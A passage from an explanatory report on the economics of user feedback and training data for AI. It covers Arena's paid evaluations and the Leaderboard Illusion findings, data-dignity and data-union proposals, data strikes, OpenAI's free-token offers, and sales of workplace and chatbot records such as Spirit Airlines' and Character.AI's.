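Arena is the clearest case of a company that sells what it learns from unpaid ratings. Visitors to its website type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking that AI companies regularly cite when they launch new models. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and supplied many of the LMSYS conversations that researchers have searched for corrections.

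In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Customers get analyses based on visitors' feedback and samples of that feedback. By June 2026 the company's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). That figure projects recent sales over a full year and isn't guaranteed income, because customers pay for what they use. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

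Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, whose business depends on paying people for their judgments. This is good evidence that AI companies regard unpaid votes as at least a partial substitute for paid judgments.

In January 2026, LMArena said that visitors had contributed 50 million votes since the previous May. If they keep voting at least that often, Arena's revenue of $100 million a year comes to no more than $2 a vote, which is close to the price of a cheap paid comparison. This estimate is very uncertain, because The Next Web gave a total of only about 10 million votes in June. Customers also pay for Arena's software, statistical analysis and reputation, so the votes account for only part of the revenue. Collecting votes doesn't guarantee a profitable business. Yupp, a competitor that had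 raised $33 million, shut down in March 2026.

Arena's visitors can use many models for free, including some unreleased ones. Its *FAQ* tells them that Arena may share their conversations, with identifying details removed, in public datasets and with companies that are improving their models. Arena's testing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), states that developers of unreleased models receive conversation data from the tests "to help them improve their models". Arena is therefore open about the exchange. When it announced its January funding, it told its visitors that "this work wouldn't exist without you", but it did not offer them a share.

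### Who gets Arena's data, and what training on it achieves

Developers have not received equal shares of the voting data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of Arena's head-to-head comparisons and estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. They estimated that 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

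The gap had several causes. Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others'. Companies could also test several unreleased versions at once, and Meta had 27 on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. When Cohere tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that ran its own model also received every prompt Arena sent to that model, whereas a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving it.

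Arena replied that it lets any developer test as many versions as its systems can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected to the figure of 8.8% for open models, saying the correct share was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding other downloadable models brings Singh and colleagues' estimate to 38.6%.

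Singh and colleagues then measured how much training on Arena data could improve a model. They fine-tuned three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights, using the same number of examples for each but varying the share from Arena. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

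| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, with most of the gain coming from the first 50,000 Arena examples. Those raised it by 19.2 points, and the next 67,000 or so raised it by only 7.2. Additional Arena data helped less the more the model already had, although part of the slowdown may have come from removing other useful examples to keep each training run at about 166,000.

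The value of the data also depended on the test. The models trained on Arena data did slightly worse on MMLU than the one trained without it, so a calculation based on that score would have given the visitors' contributions a negative value. The experiment also trained the models to imitate example answers, so it doesn't show how much the votes were worth compared with the prompts.

Arena objected that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions judged by an AI instead of human voters, so it doesn't show what would happen on Arena's live site. This is a fair criticism of the exact number. But Arena created ArenaHard, and Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between its results and the human rankings, so some advantage on the live site is likely.

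They also found overlap like Ana and Ben's in real conversations. Removing identical and nearly identical prompts from about 197,000 short conversations shrank the collection by 20% on average. The repeats still had some use. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, so a developer that had seen December's prompts knew some of January's questions in advance.

### A billion dollars among 1.2 billion people

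Even a large feedback budget would give each user little if a company divided it among all of them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If it divided $1 billion a year equally among them for their feedback, each person would get 83 cents a year, or about 7 cents a month. That would be a substantial budget, roughly equal to what Mercor takes in each year from supplying paid experts.

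Most users contribute little or nothing, so OpenAI could divide the money unequally. If it paid only the 1% of users whose feedback it found most useful, each would get about $83. Someone whose detailed corrections fixed a serious problem might deserve more. OpenAI would have to spend money to identify these people and decide what their work had achieved.

The $1 billion figure is an illustration, because OpenAI has not said how much its users' feedback is worth. Even at ten times that amount, the average would be $8.33 per user a year, less than half the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus. An equal split would make little difference to most people in rich countries, but it could matter to OpenAI, which would have to pay the whole sum.

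### Does AI feedback make human feedback less valuable?

Lambert estimates that a rating from a strong AI model costs less than a cent, at least 100 times less than a typical human judgment. A company that needs 100,000 comparisons could pay people $1 each for them, or $100,000 in total. It could instead spend $1,000 on AI judgments and $2,000 on having people check 2,000 of them. If the checks went well, the company would have little reason to pay for the other 98,000 human judgments.

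Cheap AI ratings should lower the price of routine comparisons, such as deciding which of two summaries is clearer. They should also lower the value of casual clicks, because an AI judge can predict whether people would like an answer, and a company can run it on every answer instead of the one in a thousand that might get a click.

Yet spending on human judgment has grown quickly. Handshake, another supplier of people to train AI, had annualized revenue of $550 million from this work in January 2026 and almost $1 billion in April, according to The Next Web. Mercor passed $1 billion earlier in the year. This growth suggests that companies are using AI judges alongside people, and that demand has moved towards experts who can catch mistakes the judges miss. The price of a single rating could still fall while total spending rises.

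AI models that simulate users also go out of date. Corkill argues that a simulated society might match the real one for a few months before people's habits and tastes change. Rapidata benefits from this argument because it sells human ratings, but the argument is sound, since an AI judge learned about people from older data and needs newer data to keep up.

Human feedback is hardest to replace when it reports something that happened outside the chat. An AI judge can rate a cover letter, but only the applicant knows whether it led to an interview.

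## Data dignity and other proposals to pay or empower users

Proposals to pay people for their data are older than chatbots. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the internet was making a few technology companies extremely rich on information that everyone else supplied for free. He believed paying people for it could restore the American middle class, according to World That Just Might Work's *Tech visionary JARON LANIER(2013)-WHO OWNS THE FUTURE?* (2026), which introduces an interview from that time. Lanier was thinking of sites such as Facebook and Yelp, but his argument also applies to people who correct chatbots.

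### How the idea developed

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, turned Lanier's idea into an economic argument in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). In a summary for the Brookings Institution with the same title, Lanier and Weyl object that companies treat data as capital they have found lying around. They argue that if data is the product of labor, the people who produce it should have pay and bargaining power. They mention data labor unions and even a minimum data wage.

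Also in 2018, Lanier and Weyl published *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* in the Harvard Business Review. They proposed organizations called mediators of individual data, which would negotiate with companies on behalf of their members, enforce quality standards and pass on royalties. They called the wider aim data dignity, meaning that companies should credit and pay the people whose data they profit from.

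Lanier applied this to language models in *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 New Yorker essay. He describes a model as a collaboration among the people whose text and images went into it. In a talk about the essay, UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he suggested calculating which contributions had most influenced a particular answer. A company could then credit those contributors and perhaps pay them.

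Lanier still holds this view. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports on a lecture in which he compared crediting contributors to citing sources in science. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) describes him comparing a language model to Wikipedia, except that the model's contributors are harder to see and far fewer of them volunteered. Lanier works for Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub trains on Copilot users' data by default without paying them.

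Weyl has become more interested in groups than in individuals. In *Plural Publics*, Siddarth, Weyl and Jain point out that the usual choice between privacy and publicity leaves out groups whose members want to share information only with each other.

The case for data dignity rests on a series of claims, and someone can accept the early ones but reject the later ones. Proponents argue that people's data creates value, and that this value can be traced back to them. They also argue that taking data for free lowers its quality and concentrates wealth. Finally, they argue that individuals are too weak to negotiate with large companies, so organizations should do it for them.

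### Can anyone trace a contribution?

Few people deny that user data have some value, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. Even when AI companies buy data, prices are partly guesswork. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting, notes that no company has released a test comparing training on real-world data with the alternatives. Splitting payments equally among all users would also give each very little, so supporters of paying users need a way to pay bigger contributors more.

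Working out how much each contributor deserves is harder, because exact methods such as the Shapley value take too much computation. RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl helped to start, describes a shortcut by Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). They estimate shares for whole groups of contributors, using scaling laws and the data mixture, both of which developers already know. They use scaling laws, which relate the amount of training data to a model's performance, to estimate how much there is to divide, and the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines its sources, to estimate how to divide it.

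Suppose a developer uses its scaling laws to estimate that training data account for $500 million of a model's yearly profit, and user corrections make up 2% of that data. In the simplest version of the method, the people who wrote the corrections would share $10 million.

This could work reasonably well for books or news articles, but less well for feedback. The 100,000 hearts that Meta used to train its classifier would be a negligible part of any chatbot's training mixture, yet a reward model trained on them can influence every answer the chatbot learns to give. A developer would have to measure the effect of feedback separately, for instance by training small models with and without it. Contributors would also need an auditor, because only the company knows what went into the mixture.

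### Would payment improve the data or spread the wealth?

Lanier and Weyl argue that people do better work when they have a reason to. A user who is paid for a correction might explain the mistake instead of typing "wrong" and leaving. But payment attracts people who will click on anything for money, and it could put off users who give feedback because they want to help. Lanier and Weyl respond that data unions could certify the quality of what their members supply. A company could also pay only for feedback that passes its checks, as it already does with annotators.

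Their economic evidence is data from inside Microsoft, which they use to argue that large technology companies are monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can keep the prices they pay low and buy less than would be best for society. That would explain why users are paid nothing, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on paid feedback would be better.

The claim about wealth is also uncertain. If every AI company had to pay for data, the richest could pay most easily, and smaller competitors might fall further behind. For example, in August 2026, Google outbid Mercor, a much smaller company, for the business records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines. A law could reduce this problem by tying payments to a company's revenue.

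Another proposal is to give people who supply data equity in the trained model, in proportion to what they contribute. Someone at Anthropic suggested this in a 2021 internal memo that became public as an exhibit in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The memo calls the idea "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age".

RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) credited the proposal to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The foundation's later essay says the memo's author is unknown, but that margin notes show Amodei and two colleagues taking the idea seriously. Amodei doubted that the arrangement would come about by itself, partly because of "collective action problems". A company that pays for data has higher costs than competitors that take similar data for free, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to pay first.

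Anthropic did not adopt the scheme. When it began asking consumers in 2025 to let it train on their chats, it offered better models in return but no equity. According to RadicalxChange, no other AI company has publicly proposed such a scheme.

### Bargaining alone and together

Chatbot users who dislike a company's terms can switch to another, and in theory a company could attract users by paying for their data. Lanier and Weyl call competition the most natural check on the companies' power, but they doubt it is enough, because companies with more users have lasting advantages. The large chatbot companies' terms give that doubt some support, since these companies compete on price and quality but none pays ordinary users for training data.

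Authors have more bargaining power than chatbot users because copyright protects their books, but individual deals can still pay little. Dan Cohen writes that one of his publishers expected AI licensing to bring him less than $100 for a book, while another estimated $25 per title for the year. By contrast, authors and publishers who sued Anthropic as a group settled for about $3,000 per work before costs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*.

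The two sums pay for different things. The licenses cover permission to train on a book, while the settlement resolved claims that Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies. The authors gained from acting together, but they also had a strong legal claim, whereas someone who clicks a thumbs-down owns no copyright in the click.

Several kinds of organization could bargain for users. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, compares four:

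- A data trust has trustees who must manage the data in the interest of the people who supplied them.
- A data cooperative belongs to its members, who pool their data and decide how to use them.
- A data union bargains with companies over terms and payment.
- A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, lets people vote with digital tokens and carries out some of its rules through software.

These forms overlap. In Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, Matt Prewitt of RadicalxChange imagines coalitions with millions of members, who vote on what their coalition does and can switch to another if they disagree. The choice of coalition would matter because members might lose access to a company's services if their coalition failed to reach a deal with it.

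Prewitt also objects to individual data ownership, the idea behind many earlier proposals. P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions* quotes him as saying that his data are valuable because they contain "deep, predictive insights about people I associate with". A coalition can weigh the interests of all the members its data reveal something about, but it has little reason to protect nonmembers.

Phenomenal World (2020) similarly groups "data as labor" with reforms that try to correct an unjust data economy by giving people property rights. The two camps have since moved closer together. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from a working group whose members came from a conservative family-policy institute, a privacy technology organization, RadicalxChange and a law school.

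Bargaining organizations also face practical problems. Nesta (2026), a British innovation foundation, supports data unions but warns that running one for millions of people could be expensive, and that its leaders might stop serving its members. It also describes a "cold start" problem, in which a union with few members has little to offer companies and so little to offer new members. Nesta's main example from the chatbot era is the First International Data Union, which wants its members to keep control of their AI conversations.

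U.S. antitrust law may be another obstacle. It generally forbids independent sellers to fix prices together, so people who jointly set a price for their data could be taking a legal risk. RadicalxChange wants Congress to create an exemption like the one farm cooperatives have had since 1922, with binding arbitration if talks fail. It reports that the Trump administration's legislative framework for AI also recommends letting rights holders negotiate as a group. That wording suits writers and musicians, but people who only rate answers might not qualify if Congress adopted it literally.

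### Would privacy become a luxury?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes paying people for their data because it fears that only the well-off would keep their privacy. If a chatbot company took $5 a month off the bill of anyone who shared their conversations, a surgeon could ignore the offer, but someone who struggles to pay for a phone might feel forced to accept. The company would then train disproportionately on poorer people's questions about debt and illness. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) goes further and objects to treating personal data as a tradable good at all.

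Supporters of payment can point out that companies already take most people's data by default and pay them nothing, while businesses get better protection. But in most products, a person without money can now opt out of training for free. With a discount for sharing data, opting out would cost them $5 a month.

The objection is stronger for some kinds of payment than for others. Paying people a few cents to choose the better of two summaries puts little pressure on them to reveal a secret. The danger is greatest when the company pays for whole conversations, and it disappears if everyone gets the same payment whether or not they share data.

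### One correction under five schemes

Suppose Irena, an electrician in Poland, asks a chatbot to check her plan for a bathroom circuit. The chatbot relies on an outdated safety rule, so Irena types in the current one and explains how it affects the wiring.

| Scheme | What happens to the correction | What Irena gets |
|---|---|---|
| Individual royalty | The company records that it came from her and estimates its effect on the model | A payment that depends on that effect |
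| Data union or cooperative | Her union licenses it together with other members' corrections | A share of the income and a vote on the terms |
| Public dividend | The company uses it like any other data | The same payment as everyone else who qualifies |
| Discount for sharing | The company may train on it and on her other conversations | A lower bill, even if she never corrects anything |
| Right to withhold without pay | The company may not train on it if she refuses | Privacy, but no money |

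A royalty would reward Irena's expertise best, but the company would have to keep a record that the correction was hers for as long as the model earned money. OpenAI now removes account details before training, which protects users' privacy but would make it very hard to pay them. An independent organization could hold the list of names, but it would become a tempting target for hackers.

Irena's union has a different problem, because the company already has her correction. If she has left training switched on, the company can use it for free and has no reason to buy a copy. The union would have to persuade its members to opt out and to stop rating answers, since the company can train on a rated conversation even if the user has opted out. It could then offer to sell the company permission to train on their data.

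A public dividend avoids both difficulties because it doesn't require tracing individual contributions. RadicalxChange describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders under which large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would pay a one-time tax of half their shares into a public fund, which would pay every American a dividend. OpenAI has also called for a public wealth fund that AI companies would help start. RadicalxChange prefers such funds to giving people shares directly. When Russia distributed shares in state companies to its citizens in the 1990s, well-connected buyers soon acquired them cheaply.

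Irena would get nothing from Sanders's fund because she isn't American. A dividend also wouldn't give anyone a reason to write a careful correction. It treats AI as the product of a whole society, so it suits sharing wealth better than rewarding feedback. RadicalxChange reports a worry that people who receive money from AI companies might become less willing to object to what those companies do.

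A discount is the easiest scheme to run, but it pays users for access to their data regardless of its quality. Irena would get the same discount as someone who used the chatbot only to write birthday messages.

A right to withhold data from training is simpler still, and most users already have some version of it. But a company that can't train on users' data can still learn from it in other ways. Chavez (2026) points out in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore* that OpenAI studied 17 million messages from 1,764 business customers and compared them with the customers' financial results. Its models had not trained on those messages, but its staff could still learn how the customers worked. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software, so he benefits when businesses worry about this.

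### Data strikes

Users can also withhold their data together in order to put pressure on a company. Nicholas Vincent and his colleagues call this a data strike in *Data Leverage*. They suggest predicting its effect from a learning curve, which shows how a model's performance changes with the amount of training data. A common form is

error = c · n^(−α),

where n is the number of examples, c is a constant and α determines how quickly more data help. If a share s of equally useful examples disappears, the error is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−α).

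| Share of data withheld | Increase in error if α is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 26% |

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but the pattern is typical. Each extra example helps less than the one before, so a company with plenty of data can lose a fifth of it with little effect. A strike by a particular group could do more damage. If nearly all of a chatbot's Welsh-speaking users joined, its Welsh might stop improving even though the company had lost only a tiny part of its data.

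Diminishing returns help users who go beyond withholding their data and give it to a competitor, which Vincent and his colleagues call conscious data contribution. Suppose a small company starts with 0.1% as much data as the market leader. With α at 0.1, its error is twice the leader's. If a fifth of the leader's users give the small company copies of their data, its error falls to 17% above the leader's, which closes more than four-fifths of the gap.

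Simulations with real datasets have given similar results. In 2021, Vincent and Brent Hecht found that a small competitor receiving data from 20% of users could in some cases get 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance. Vincent, Hecht and Shilad Sen had earlier simulated strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and concluded that strikes could be effective. Neither study involved chatbots. Chatbots also learn from public text, paid annotators and automatic checks, which a strike by users would not affect.

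A strike's effect also depends on when the company needs the data. A strike does nothing to a model that has already learned from the strikers' conversations, and *Data Leverage* notes that strikes work better if regulations force companies to retrain or delete their models regularly. But Cursor updates its coding models with user reactions from the last few hours, so strikers who opted out of training could interrupt that supply almost immediately.

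A data strike is easier for users than a boycott because most can opt out of training and keep using the product. It may also need little central organization, as hashtag campaigns have shown. However, only the company knows how many people have opted out, so strikers can't prove their numbers to journalists or each other unless a union keeps count. No chatbot company appears to have faced an organized data strike.

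### What AI companies already pay for

OpenAI doesn't train on data from its API by default, so it rewards some business customers who let it do so. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organizations get free tokens every day on the traffic they share.

| What the customer shares | What OpenAI offers |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, larger models | Up to 1 million free tokens a day, or 250,000 for customers in the two lowest usage tiers |
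| Prompts and answers, smaller models | Up to 10 million free tokens a day, or 2.5 million in those tiers |
| Evaluations, which are tests of a model | Up to seven free runs a week |
| Data for reinforcement fine-tuning | A discount on using the resulting model |

If a million tokens cost $5, a customer that used the whole allowance for larger models every day would save about $1,800 a year. The list of eligible models ends with GPT-5.6, so it leaves out OpenAI's newest ones. OpenAI hasn't said how many customers take part, and it can end the free tokens with 30 days' notice.

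The offer grants free tokens according to the amount of traffic shared, with no bonus for a useful correction. The tokens go to the API customer, who may not have written the prompts. For example, a travel company that builds an assistant on OpenAI's API can earn them by sharing its travelers' conversations. OpenAI requires the company to have permission to share the conversations but doesn't require it to pass on the savings. People with personal ChatGPT accounts get no comparable offer.

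The ChatGPT Data Collective tries to pay those people. It began in July 2025 with backing from the Vana Foundation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Members export their ChatGPT histories, including any feedback they gave, and upload them to a shared dataset. According to Techzine's *ChatGPT Data Collective gives users control over their data*, members receive digital tokens based on the quantity and quality of their data. Token holders vote on who may use the dataset. Techzine gives neither a token price nor a member count, so it isn't clear that anybody has earned a meaningful amount. If votes are proportional to tokens, the heaviest ChatGPT users will also have the most influence.

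AI companies are spending much more on workplace records, such as emails, chat messages and files, because these show how people carry out long tasks together. Surge AI, for example, uses such records to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents can practice. The price depends on quality, and Nick Heiner of Surge AI says one company's Slack messages can be worth more than another's messages, emails and calendars combined.

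Failed startups are a growing source of AI training data. SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, began selling their data in April 2026. By October it had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*. One founder, Keelan Miskell, got about $25,000 for his company's code and expected another $15,000 for its files and messages. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports six-figure sales, often without the knowledge of the people who wrote the messages. Buyers also approach individuals. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes an offer to a journalist.

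The best-documented sale is Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' records for $10 million. The records include about 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages and 176,000 employee records, so the price is less than 2 cents per message or $57 per employee record. Both figures are too high because the price also covers other material, such as booking and frequent flyer information (Broderick, 2026, *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*).

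The flight attendants' union objected to the sale, and 121 members of Congress criticized it. Google then agreed to leave out medical information, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also promised not to try to identify anyone and accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen with the union. Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions withdrew their objections too. A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*.

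This is good evidence that an organized group can change the terms of a data sale. The unions already had members, lawyers and a court in which to object, so they didn't have to start from nothing, as a new data union would. They won limits on what Google would receive, but none of the reported terms gives employees a share of the $10 million. The limits may also be inadequate. *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, from the privacy group EPIC, quotes a WIRED article in which EPIC's general counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, doubts that anonymizing the records can remove every risk.

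Chatbot conversations have now come up for sale in the same way. The company behind Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Chats for Sale* (Tart, 2026) reports an opening bid of $10 million for its app and user data, including chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts. Even if the whole bid is for the data, that is less than 48 cents per account. State officials say the chats include conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and over two million of the accounts belong to children.
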